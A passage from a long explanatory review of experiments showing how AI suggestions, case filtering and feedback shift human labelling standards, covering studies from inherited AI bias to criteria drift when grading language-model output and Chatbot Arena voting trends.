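People also pick up habits from colleagues, so Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the network. A new group saw the first group's answers to 100 arrays, and each member then judged ten new arrays. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more often than the first group. Another 50 people then completed the six blocks with answers from this new group. In two more versions, the researchers gave participants a false description of their partner.

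| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | "More sad" answers, first block to last | Changed their answer when the partner disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 32% |
| People | Another person | No significant trend (average 51.5%) | 11% |

Participants were influenced both by the answers and by who they thought had produced them. The same network had about half as much effect on people who thought it was a person. Ordinary human answers had no effect when they were correctly described as human, but they influenced participants who believed an AI had produced them.

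Glickman and Sharot observed that interaction between people did not amplify bias, but this is weak evidence that people learn more slowly from each other than from a machine. The human partners had little bias to pass on, under five points compared with the network's fifteen. With an α of 0.23, participants who started at 50.6% would have risen by about 1.8 points on average. They rose by 0.85 points, which is within one standard error (1.3) of that prediction. The comparisons using falsely described partners are better evidence, because the answers stayed the same and only participants' beliefs about the partner changed.

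For the complaints team, how biased the machine is may matter more than the fact that it is a machine. A colleague with an unusual idea of "urgent" also influences others, but usually applies that idea less consistently and reaches fewer people.

### Other tasks, and what people notice

In a second set of experiments, participants estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen moved from left to right. The researchers wrote three simple programs to act as the AI. One always gave the correct percentage, one gave answers that were 25 points too high on average, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions. Participants decided how much weight to give the program before they saw its answer, so they could not copy it.

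Among 120 people who worked with all three programs, the average overestimate rose from 0.6 points at baseline to 2.7 with the biased program. The program that erred in both directions produced no significant bias, as would be expected if people learn consistent bias rather than inaccuracy in general. Among another 50 people who worked only with the biased program for five blocks, estimates rose by five points on average, and by about one more point with each block.

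Five points is only a fifth of the program's error, whereas in the faces task people had covered about three-quarters of the distance to the machine by the last block. The fraction people absorb evidently depends heavily on the task, so an α from one experiment is a poor guide to how fast an office would drift.

The accurate program improved people's unaided estimates, reducing their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. In a separate group that used only this program, the improvement grew from block to block. If the complaints team's AI system recognised dangerous complaints better than the staff did, the staff could also learn from it to recognise them better.

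As with the product summaries, people were poor judges of what had influenced them. They said the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, and the biased one no more than the erratic one. But when Glickman and Sharot put the changes in bias and accuracy on a common scale, they found that the accurate and biased programs had influenced people equally.

People can also learn a machine's way of classifying from examples, without seeing its answer to each case. In a third experiment, 50 people looked at pictures of financial managers produced by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. When asked to choose the likeliest financial manager from six photographs, they picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards. A comparison group that looked at abstract patterns instead went from 28% to 27%. People had learned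 an idea of a typical financial manager from the pictures and applied it to new faces. In an office, the examples in an AI-written training guide could have a similar effect.

These experiments tested people during or immediately after exposure. Glickman and Sharot say that how long the bias lasts remains an open question.

### When people accept suggested labels

Much everyday labelling with AI skips the first step of the loop, because the AI's suggestion is on the screen before the person has formed a view. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) examined how this affects the labels, with 410 paid online annotators and more than 7,000 annotations.

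The study mainly used 200 quotations from community conversations in New York about vaccination and the Covid pandemic. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" and "Employers". Some worked without help, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a list of suggested tags, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or labels already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each quotation, and the researchers counted a label if at least three of them chose it.

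These majority decisions included 40% of GPT-4's proposed labels when annotators saw no suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they did, depending on the form of the suggestions. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, but on 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

The distribution of labels changed too. Unaided annotators applied the label "basing decisions on data", a reason for getting vaccinated, to four quotations, while those who saw a plain list of suggestions applied it to 19. A health department that relied on the assisted labels would think a rare motive was common.

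Annotators took 66 to 79 seconds per quotation with GPT-4's suggestions and 54 seconds without them, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Those who had suggestions were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better, but they did no better or worse on questions that checked basic understanding.

An organisation could easily mistake the shifted labels for proof that its AI system works well. The usual measure of agreement is the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds, up to a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 on average against the labels of unaided annotators, and 0.79 against the labels of annotators who had seen its suggestions. The model's labels were identical in both cases, and the score was higher only because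 the annotators who had seen them chose labels closer to the model's.

A second model would not have been an independent check. Schroeder and colleagues also tested Llama, which agreed more with GPT-4 (0.62) than with the unaided annotators (0.44). When Llama supplied the suggestions, its agreement with the annotators also rose, to 0.79.

The models and the people may have used some labels for different concepts. GPT-4 scored only 0.20 on "Health Education & Support" against unaided annotators, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that it may have applied the label to a different concept. Against assisted annotators, the score rose to 0.76. If GPT-4 was using a different concept, the category's meaning has changed in the recorded labels, although the annotators who accepted them may never have changed their minds about what the words mean.

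The experiment shows that suggestions influenced labels at the time, but it does not test whether that influence carried over. Each annotator worked in a single condition, and nobody who had seen suggestions later labeled quotations without them. Unpaid or expert annotators might also have resisted the suggestions more. Even if the influence does not carry over, the labels remain on record. If the complaints team files accepted suggestions as its own decisions, new staff will study them as precedents and the vendor may train the next model on them. The category's meaning in the team's records can then drift even if every employee, working alone, would still apply it as before.

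Recommendations can also push people away from their usual judgements. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, ran four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits to match photographs of strangers, first alone and then with what they believed was advice from an AI. Advice that followed gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped than the ones they had made alone, while advice that contradicted the stereotypes eliminated and even reversed the bias. The advice was on the screen when people chose, so this too is a one-time influence.

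### After the machine is switched off

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports an early test of whether the effect persists after people stop using the machine. The task is close to the definition of interpretation drift because it gives people a written rule that never changes. Participants looked at pictures of invented tissue samples made up of dark and light cells. A sample was positive for a fictitious disease if it had more dark cells than light ones, or, for half of the participants, more light cells than dark ones. Everybody practised first and had to show that they could apply the rule.

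In the second of three experiments, one group then classified 60 samples with an AI recommendation above each picture, while the other group worked alone. The AI was correct on 50 samples but wrongly classified the ten with 40% dark cells as positive. Both groups then classified 25 more samples without help.

All participants in the third experiment went through both conditions, in different orders. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) later repeated the design with a comparison group that never had assistance, this time using an AI that erred on samples with 60% dark cells.

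| Errors on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong | With the AI | After the AI was off | People who had not used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| Vicente and Matute 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| Vicente and Matute 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |

In all three experiments, people kept making the machine's mistake after they no longer had its help. The error rate roughly halved in the second 2023 experiment but did not fall significantly in the third. In the 2026 experiment, a group that had read a warning about AI errors made this mistake 15% of the time after the AI was turned off.

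The bias also spread to cases on which the AI had never given a recommendation. In the second experiment of 2023, the unassisted phase included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule could not classify them. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for those who hadn't. In the third experiment, the averages were 3.7 and 2.7.

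A person who fully adopted the AI's classification would have moved the boundary like this, with the numbers giving the percentage of dark cells:

```
The written rule:     20 · 30 · 40 | 60 · 70 · 80
After the biased AI:  20 · 30 | 40 · 60 · 70 · 80
```

Most people did not go that far. The average in the second experiment was 18%, with a standard deviation of 31 points, which suggests that some participants copied the error often and many hardly copied it at all.

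Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have learned a new criterion, or they may have stopped looking closely while the AI was on and needed time to take control again. The error rates on other samples favour the first explanation. A sample with 60% dark cells is as close to the boundary as one with 40%, so inattention alone should have caused mistakes on both. But in the 2023 experiments, people who had used the AI misclassified only 1% or 2% of the 60% samples once it was off.

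People also learned the AI's error even though they could have caught it. The rule was simple, unaided people applied it almost perfectly, and 81% of participants in the third experiment of 2023 said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations. Practicing without the AI first did not prevent the error either. Participants who did so made the AI's mistake 7% of the time while unaided and 37% of the time once the recommendations appeared.

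The 2026 experiment took about 13 minutes in total, and the unassisted phase directly followed the assisted one. Vicente and Matute have shown that people keep making the learned error once the machine is removed, but not that they still make it the next day. Participants also couldn't learn of their mistakes from colleagues, patients or outcomes, as staff in a real clinic might.

### When the machine gives its reasons

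Unlike labels, which show people where a machine draws the line, explanations show what it considers, so they might also lead people to reweight features. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) tested this by comparing people who saw only an AI's predictions with people who also saw how much each feature had contributed to them.

In the first study, 607 people decided whether to lend money to strangers. They knew ten traits of each stranger, such as how patient, agreeable or competitive the person was. They made ten decisions alone, then twenty with the AI, then ten more alone about the same borrowers as in the first ten. The researchers used these decisions to estimate how much weight people gave each trait.

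After the AI was removed, people who had seen only its predictions returned to their original weights, but those who had seen explanations returned only partway. The AI had relied most on competitiveness, which counted against a borrower, and patience, which counted in the borrower's favour. With the AI gone, explanations still raised the weight people gave to competitiveness by 149% and to patience by 59%.

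Agreeableness was the trait people had cared about most, but the explanations showed that it hardly mattered. People gave it 45% less weight while the explanations were on the screen, then went back to weighting it as before. The explanations thus had a lasting effect only where they confirmed what people already thought.

The lasting change made decisions worse. In the final stage, people who had seen explanations made the more profitable choice 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who had seen only predictions. The first group had already distrusted highly competitive borrowers too much, and the explanations encouraged them to distrust these borrowers even more.

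A second study measured the beliefs of 153 property professionals directly. Before and after pricing eight flats, they stated how much features such as a balcony added to a flat's price per square metre. Those who priced the flats alone and those who saw only predictions changed their estimates by about €165 on average, while those who saw explanations changed theirs by €299.

Bauer and colleagues describe this change with a formula from the statistician Morris DeGroot:

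new belief = a × old belief + (1 − a) × explanation

This is the updating formula from the start of the section, applied to a belief about one feature instead of a share of cases, with α equal to 1 − a. Explanations moved about a quarter of the weight from the old belief to the machine's figure. Someone who thought a balcony added €200 and saw an explanation with a figure of €600 would then believe it added roughly €300.

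But α varied between beliefs. The pull was about 50% stronger when the explanation and the expert agreed on whether a feature raised or lowered the price, although agreement made no difference for beliefs that experts held with little confidence. A single fixed fraction is therefore too simple for experienced staff, who may learn much more readily from a machine when its explanations confirm their existing beliefs than when they contradict them.

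Bare predictions had no lasting effect here, although bare labels did in the experiments with faces and tissue samples. One likely reason is that the faces and cells varied along a single visible dimension, so people could tell from the answers alone where the machine's boundary lay. Here, people could not easily work out from twenty predictions which of ten traits had driven them. If that is right, a system that only suggests "urgent" is more likely to shift the team's threshold for urgency, while one that adds "because the customer has waited three weeks" could also change which factors the team considers.

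### A case that lasted three years

These experiments lasted minutes or hours. A longer observation comes from SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto. A research team there developed a model for children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a build-up of urine. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes a silent trial, in which the researchers ran the model on current patients without using it to guide their care. A nurse practitioner named Rickard found that she could predict the model's output. Over three years, the share of these children whom she sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%.

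The hospital's researchers call this *induced belief revision*, an unconscious intuition that clinicians develop from collecting and labelling data. Rickard may have learned from the model's answers, from preparing cases for it, or from three more years of practice. Studying one clinician without a comparison group cannot separate these effects.

The change was in the direction she wanted. Medical Xpress (2024) quotes her hope that the model will reduce the number of low-risk cases that go on to a scan. But the fall alone does not show whether she became better at spotting the children who need a scan or only raised her threshold for ordering one.

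## How the mix of cases a machine passes on moves a category's boundary

A machine can change how people apply a category without suggesting labels. Many AI systems sort cases before anyone sees them, closing the simple ones, sending the serious ones to a specialist or passing the doubtful ones to a person. Even if people label every case that reaches them and never see how the machine classified it, the sorting determines how common the category seems to them.

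Suppose the gas and electricity supplier receives 1,000 complaints in a month, of which 200 are urgent, a prevalence of 20%. If an AI system answers 500 trivial complaints by itself, the team sees the other 500, and 40% of those are urgent. If the system instead sends 150 obvious emergencies straight to the engineers, the team sees 850 complaints, and only 6% are urgent. In general, the prevalence after filtering is

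p′ = ph ÷ (ph + (1 − p)f)

where p is the prevalence before filtering, h is the share of urgent complaints that the system passes on to the team, and f is the share of other complaints that it passes on. In the first example h is 1 and f is 0.375. In the second, h is 0.25 and f is 1.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, describe hospital laboratories that already work like this. An automated analyser screens blood samples first. Disease is then more common in the images a technologist sees than in the original samples, and more common still in the images a pathologist sees.

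### When clear cases become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked them whether each dot was blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share held for the first 200 dots and then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had called not blue at the start, while the first group's judgments had not changed.

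The effect still appeared when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer, when the drop in their number was sudden, and when students were asked to judge each colour the same way throughout. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent students reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer borderline dots blue.

Two further experiments used categories closer to those used in office work. In one, 48 students judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was a threat. Once threatening faces became rare, students began to see neutral faces as threats. In the other, participants acted as a research ethics board and ruled on 240 proposed studies. Once unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Each experiment measured a change over one session, and none tested whether it lasted.

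One explanation is that people judge each case against the others they have seen. In range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965, a judgement depends partly on an item's position in the range and partly on its rank among the items. A dot that lies 45% of the way from the purplest to the bluest is bluer than 45% of the dots if both halves of the range are equally common, but bluer than 81% of them if only 10% of dots come from the blue half. Someone who gives position and rank equal weight would score the dot at 45% in the first case and 63% in the second. The second score is above the midpoint, so they would now call the dot "blue".

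*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes two experiments that reproduced the colour shift. Range-frequency theory could predict the shift's size and timing, but a rival model could too, so the results do not show which process causes it.

### When people miss rare targets

Search experiments had long suggested the opposite. In these experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag or a letter T among Ls. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which people missed four times as large a share of the targets when prevalence was 1% as when it was 50%.

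*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before saying "yes", with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

People can miss a target without the category's boundary having moved. They give up a search sooner when targets are rare, and Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to lapses of attention. Neither explanation involves a change in what counts as a weapon. But when targets are rare, people also raise their threshold for calling something a target in tasks where they judge one item at a time and have nothing to search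 through.

Raising it can be sensible. Signal detection theory gives the threshold that leads to the fewest mistakes:

c = ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ d′

Here p is the prevalence, d′ is sensitivity and ln is the natural logarithm. The threshold c is a position on the line of evidence, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the average target and the average non-target. A positive c means the observer needs stronger evidence to say "yes". The formula assumes that both kinds of case follow normal curves of equal width, that the observer knows p, and that a miss is as bad as a false alarm.

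It follows from comparing odds. For a case at position x on the line, the odds that it is a target are (p ÷ (1 − p)) × e^(d′x). The observer should say "yes" when these odds exceed 1, and solving for x gives the formula. The share of targets that the observer catches is then Φ(d′/2 − c), and the share of non-targets that raise a false alarm is Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. With a d′ of 1.5, the results are:

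| Prevalence | Best threshold (c) | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| 20% | 0.92 | 43% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.46 | 24% | 1% |

At 10% prevalence, the ideal observer misses three-quarters of the targets but makes fewer mistakes overall. In 1,000 cases, the old threshold of 0 would produce 227 mistakes (23 misses and 204 false alarms), while the new one produces 88 (76 misses and 12 false alarms).

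But if a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the best threshold at 10% prevalence returns to 0. A complaints team that became stricter about what it called dangerous as dangerous complaints grew rarer could therefore make fewer mistakes overall while doing more harm.

The formula does not predict the result with the blue dots. As p falls, c can only rise, so an observer who followed the formula would call fewer borderline dots blue. The formula also assumes that the observer is trying to minimise mistakes and knows how common the category is. In the dot task, there were no mistakes to minimise because whether a purplish dot is blue has no correct answer, and nobody told the students how common blue dots were. A student who did not notice the change would have kept the same threshold, so failing to notice cannot explain a shift in the opposite direction to the one the formula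 predicts.

A different aim, keeping the rate of "yes" answers constant, would produce that shift. Suppose a person is used to saying "yes" half the time and takes any change in that rate as a sign that they have become too strict. With a d′ of 1.5 and a prevalence of 10%, they would have to lower c to about −0.63 to maintain it. They would then catch 92% of the targets but raise a false alarm on 45% of the non-targets.

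### Feedback largely decides the direction

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found opposite shifts in the same people, depending on whether they got feedback. The 51 people analysed each judged 600 coloured dots while being told whether each answer was right, and another 600 without being told. In each set, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. Once blue dots were rare, people became less likely to call a dot of a given colour blue if they had feedback, and more likely if they didn't. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, so the shifts were in how blue a dot had to be before they called it blue.

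Lyu and colleagues suggest that people monitor different things with and without feedback. Without it, they can notice only that they are saying "yes" less often, and may conclude that they have become too strict. People who get feedback learn that most of their mistakes are false alarms, because there are now many more non-targets, so they become stricter.

A second experiment replaced the dots with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. Feedback again made people stricter. Without feedback, people widened the category only if they had not just completed the part with feedback.

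Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, extended this to visual search. When targets were rare, misses increased among 106 people who got feedback. Among another 98 who got no feedback, false alarms increased and misses did not reliably change.

Later experiments with blood cells did not show the widening that Levari and colleagues had found. Lyu and colleagues asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out blasts, abnormal white cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Blasts made up half of the images at first and then 20%. With feedback, both groups became stricter about what they called a blast when blasts grew rarer, although the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly.

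How clear the category is and what people already know may also explain why. In their review of earlier work, Lyu and colleagues note that widening appears most reliably for categories with no clear standard, such as "blue" or "unethical", and less reliably for tasks such as matching faces. By that measure, "urgent" and "abusive" are more likely to widen than "blast cell". When researchers announce that targets are rare, people can become stricter even without feedback, which suggests that feedback works partly by teaching people how common targets are.

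Feedback after every answer is also unusual at work. Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback enlarged the shift in search tasks. They warn that laboratory studies may overstate how strict people become in workplaces where they rarely learn whether they were right.

### What people carry into the next batch

People can keep a threshold they learned from one mix of cases when the mix changes. In the blood-cell experiment, novices who began without feedback started with a threshold of 0.04, close to neutral. Those who had just finished a batch that included feedback and had few blasts started the same task at 0.89. They stayed that strict through 120 images, half of which were blasts.

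Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, tested how long this carry-over lasts. On DiagnosUs, a medical labelling app, 803 people judged whether pictures of skin lesions showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each batch had 80 pictures, of which either 20% or 50% were melanomas, and people received feedback on either every answer or none.

People were stricter about what they called a melanoma after a batch with feedback and few melanomas, and looser after a batch with feedback and many, whatever the next batch contained. Batches without feedback had no significant effect on the next one. The shift was as large in the second half of the next batch as in the first, and Wolfe found no sign that it faded with time, even when people returned more than a day later.

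This is stronger evidence that the effects last than the experiments on learning from a machine's labels provide, because those tested people immediately afterwards. But the effects were small to moderate, participants chose when to return, and only 16% of the pairs of batches were at least a day apart.

### A field experiment on a labelling platform

If feedback sets the threshold, an organisation can change the threshold by choosing the feedback. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tried this on DiagnosUs, where 290 users competed for small cash prizes by identifying blasts.

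Two-thirds of the images were the actual work, and for every user 20% of these were blasts. The other third had known answers, and users got feedback only on those. In half of the groups, 20% of the images with feedback were blasts, and in the other half 50% were. The researchers also varied the form of the answer, so some users said yes or no while others gave a probability on a slider.

When blasts were rare in the feedback, individual users missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the work images and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the other cells. Balanced feedback reduced the misses and increased the false alarms, bringing the two error rates much closer together. The work images had not changed, so users were treating the same kinds of cell differently. Feedback may not be the whole cause, because the balanced groups also saw more blasts overall. A third of their images had a prevalence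 of 50% and two-thirds had a prevalence of 20%, which gives 30% overall.

Labelling platforms usually combine several people's answers. This removes errors only if people do not share them, so adding reviewers can't restore a boundary that all of them have moved. Epping and colleagues show this with earlier laboratory data in which students knew that 10% of the cells were blasts. Individual students missed 51% of the blasts, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. If each person independently catches a share q of the targets, a majority of three catches q³ + 3q²(1 − q). When q is 40%, the majority catches only 35%.

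Probabilities preserve information that a yes-or-no vote discards. With rare blasts in the feedback, averaging nine probabilities led to far fewer misses than averaging nine yes-or-no answers. They also allow *recalibration*, a correction based on the images with known answers:

ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) = α ln(r ÷ (1 − r)) + β

Here r is the reported probability and f is the corrected one. The parameter α spreads the answers out or draws them together, and β moves them all up or down. The researchers fitted both parameters to each user separately, then to the averages of nine users.

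| Labels when 20% of feedback images were blasts | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One user, uncorrected | About 35–40% | About 10–15% |
| One user, corrected individually | 58% | About 3% |
| Nine users, yes or no | 28% | Below about 3% |
| Nine users, corrected individually | About 55% | Below about 3% |
| Nine users, corrected individually and then as a group | About 9% | About 3% |

Correcting users one by one made the misses worse. Epping and colleagues suggest that each user had seen too few images with known answers for a stable correction. After this step, the averages for blasts were still much too low. Of the cells with an average between 29% and 43%, about 75% were blasts. If α were 1, a β of about 1.7 would raise the middle of that range, 36%, to 75%. The group correction made this kind of adjustment, which raised the averages for many blasts above 50%.

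Epping and colleagues then trained image-recognition models on the labels and tested them on new images. The models largely reproduced the pattern in their labels, missing more blasts when the labels came from users whose feedback had contained few blasts. Under that condition, the models trained on group-corrected labels missed the fewest. Yes-or-no labels that missed 28% of blasts produced models that missed 24%, so the models did not miss quite as many as their labels had. But the models' probabilities were less accurate than those in the labels.

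Recalibration corrects the labels without changing the labeller's own threshold. Balanced feedback changes that threshold, and Wolfe's results suggest that the change could last into later work.

### A content-review queue

Suppose a social media platform's rule is to remove any post that abuses a named person. Users report 10,000 posts a day, and 2,000 of them break the rule. The platform then introduces an AI system that removes 1,600 of the most blatant violations by itself. Reviewers now see 8,400 posts, of which 400 break the rule, so the prevalence of violations among the posts they see has fallen from 20% to about 5%.

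The experiments suggest opposite outcomes, depending on what reviewers learn about their decisions:

| | Reviewers get no feedback | Reviewers get quick feedback on every decision |
|---|---|---|
| The AI removes blatant abuse, so abuse becomes rare in the queue | More borderline posts count as abuse | Fewer borderline posts count as abuse |
| The AI passes on mainly suspected abuse, so abuse becomes common in the queue | Fewer borderline posts count as abuse | More borderline posts count as abuse |

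In the top left case, reviewers might start removing sarcastic replies they would have left up a year earlier. The platform's figures would then understate how much abuse the AI had taken out of the queue. In the top right case, reviewers would learn that most of their mistakes were wrongful removals and start letting real abuse through.

Most platforms would fall between the two columns because their feedback tends to be one-sided. Someone whose post is removed can appeal, but a wrongly approved post may never come up again. Wolfe describes a similar imbalance at airports, where staff open a suspicious bag on the spot but probably never hear about a weapon they missed. If one-sided feedback has the same effect as full feedback, appeals would narrow what reviewers count as abuse. In 2021, Lyu and colleagues named delayed and incomplete feedback as a question for future work.

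The researchers in these experiments set the mix of cases themselves instead of using a real AI filter. In the dot and face tasks, they made clear cases rarer but didn't remove them. A filter that removes every blatant post also narrows the range of cases, which, according to range-frequency theory, would make the worst remaining posts look even worse.

It would also remove the easy decisions, which people may use to estimate prevalence when nobody tells them what it is. Zylberberg, Wolpert and Shadlen (2018) argue in *Counterfactual Reasoning Underlies the Learning of Priors in Decision Making* that people can learn how common something is from their own decisions, without feedback. Reviewers who see only doubtful posts would have less evidence for estimating prevalence.

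Reviewers also often know that a system selected the post, and they may take this as a sign that it is probably abusive. The dots and cells in the experiments came with no such hint. The experiments lasted from under an hour to six days, while a review queue runs for years and its mix can change with every update to the filter.

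## How judging machine output changes the standard applied to it

Many people who work with AI spend part of the day judging its output, deciding whether a draft is good enough to send or whether a summary covers what matters. Few start with a full definition of "good enough". They work it out as they read, so the output helps set the standard they judge it by.

### Standards that form during grading

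Shankar and colleagues came across criteria drift while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps software developers check a language model's output automatically (*Who Validates the Validators?*). EvalGen suggests criteria, writes several possible checks for each, and asks the developer to mark a sample of outputs good or bad. It then keeps the checks that agree best with the developer's marks.

Nine people who built products with language models tried the tool on 100 tweets. The model had to extract up to three well-known names from each tweet, describe each in a sentence and leave out hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

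The nine participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered their criteria by grading. Five of them wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of failure they had not thought of. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them had required the extracted items to be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output that contained an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass those in which most of the items were proper nouns.

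That second kind of change is interpretation drift, and in this example it is a threshold shift. Adding a criterion, by contrast, changes the written standard, where colleagues can see it.

Participants interpreted the rule about hashtags differently. One did not want the model to extract a company that appeared only as "#Nike", while another accepted "Nike" as long as the symbol was removed. The first participant could state the stricter rule only after grading several outputs, so the original instruction had been too vague to have a settled meaning that could drift.

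Another participant twice marked an output bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks. People can therefore change their minds without their marks showing it.

Agreement between people can hide differences too. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged chatbot answers over three rounds. They relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references, and merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions. Even when they all gave an answer the same score, their reasons sometimes differed.

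Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled their participants' criteria, because the criteria had changed in response to the outputs and a new model would produce new kinds of output. The argument is plausible, but one short session with nine people cannot test it. Nobody graded the same outputs again after a break, so the study shows how standards form when people first see the outputs, but not what happens to those standards over months.

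### How "be concise" changes its meaning

Suppose the complaints team's AI system also drafts replies to customers, and its instructions include "be concise". The employee who checks the drafts has never had to define "concise", but if asked on the first morning, she would say it means fewer than 100 words.

Most of the drafts have between 120 and 200 words. The 120-word drafts look short beside the others and read well, so she starts to pass them. So far she has changed only her threshold for length. One EvalGen participant suggested doing something similar on purpose, by plotting the word counts of a batch of outputs and looking for unusual ones. A limit chosen that way depends on the model that wrote the batch.

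Then she rejects a 60-word draft reply to a customer who has smelled gas, because it leaves out the emergency phone number. The next day she rejects a 90-word draft because 30 of the words are apologies. By now she has stopped thinking about word counts, and to her "concise" means that a reply contains everything the customer needs and nothing else.

| Draft | Concise on the first morning? | Concise after 50 drafts? |
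|---|---|---|
| 120 words, all of them needed | No | Yes |
| 60 words, emergency number missing | Yes | No |
| 90 words, 30 of them apologies | Yes | No |

All three verdicts have reversed, although the instruction still reads "be concise". She has redefined the word, and most people would prefer her new definition. But the model has received only the original two words, and a colleague who has read other drafts may still be judging by length. Her pass rate from the first week also measures something different from her pass rate now.

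Several EvalGen participants recognised that code can check some criteria, such as word count, better than they could. But if software had enforced the length limit in this case, it would have kept applying the definition that she had good reason to abandon.

### Tools that put the changes in writing

Some newer tools are designed for changing standards and try to record the changes. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes a system for people who write instructions for a language model. The system generates borderline cases that the current instruction may not cover. When the user marks the model's response to one of them as wrong, the system prompts the user for a reason and generates three similar cases to test whether the reason applies more widely. It then suggests a revised instruction and runs it on every case saved so far.

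Lee and Kahng tried this with 16 university students in South Korea. Each student wrote moderation rules for a campus forum and for a restaurant review site, using the full system for one and a simpler editor for the other. They had up to ten minutes for each.

| | Full system | Simpler editor |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the instruction | 111 words | 81 words |
| Students who stated exceptions or limits | 13 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
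| Students who included concrete examples | 9 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Agreement between the model and the student (F1) | 0.69 | 0.56 |

For the last row, the students labelled 20 real comments, and the researchers checked how well a model following each student's instruction reproduced those labels. One student said that seeing varied examples of criticism had helped them set more detailed standards.

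With such a tool, "be concise" would probably become a paragraph that mentions the emergency number. The wording would change along with the meaning, so colleagues could compare versions and object. However, the students labelled the comments only after they had finished writing, so the study does not measure how far anyone's standard moved. The F1 scores measure how well the students had expressed their final standards.

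The system also influences that standard by selecting the borderline cases and offering two ready-made reasons whenever a user marks a response wrong. One student found this helpful because reasons are hard to put into words. But a person who picks a ready-made reason may be adopting a criterion the system supplied instead of expressing their own.

Attune, the tool described in *Who's Keeping Score?*, goes further. It scores texts such as student essays or patient records. A language model first compares pairs of texts and gives reasons for preferring one, and the tool turns these reasons into a list of criteria before the user has scored anything. One of the eight experts who tried it liked having criteria based on the actual essays. This expert said that with no rubric, or with one written in advance, it is "easy to be harsh for the first couple essays", which would be a threshold shift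 within a single batch of essays.

Attune might prevent such a shift, though the study did not measure whether it did. The experts checked the machine's criteria at the start, quickly came to trust them and rarely went back to them. Their standards may have settled early because they accepted the machine's. Attune's developers warn that a model's stated reasons for a judgement may not be what caused it, and that a tidy list of criteria can give a false sense of objectivity.

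### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

To find out whether many people's standards move in the same direction, researchers need a long series of judgements about something that has not changed. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on 2,231 pairs of "frozen" models. A model counted as frozen if it was a dated version that its vendor had published as fixed, or if its published weights could not change. Voters learned the models' names only after voting, so a model's reputation could not affect their votes.

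The researchers compared each pair only with itself at other times. On average, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. By August 2024, the share for a given pair was an estimated 17.8 points higher than in May 2023.

That total comes from many short, overlapping records. Most of the votes (92%) date from 2024, and a typical vote concerned a pair that had been on the site for about two months. Among the few pairs with more than six months of votes, the rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month.

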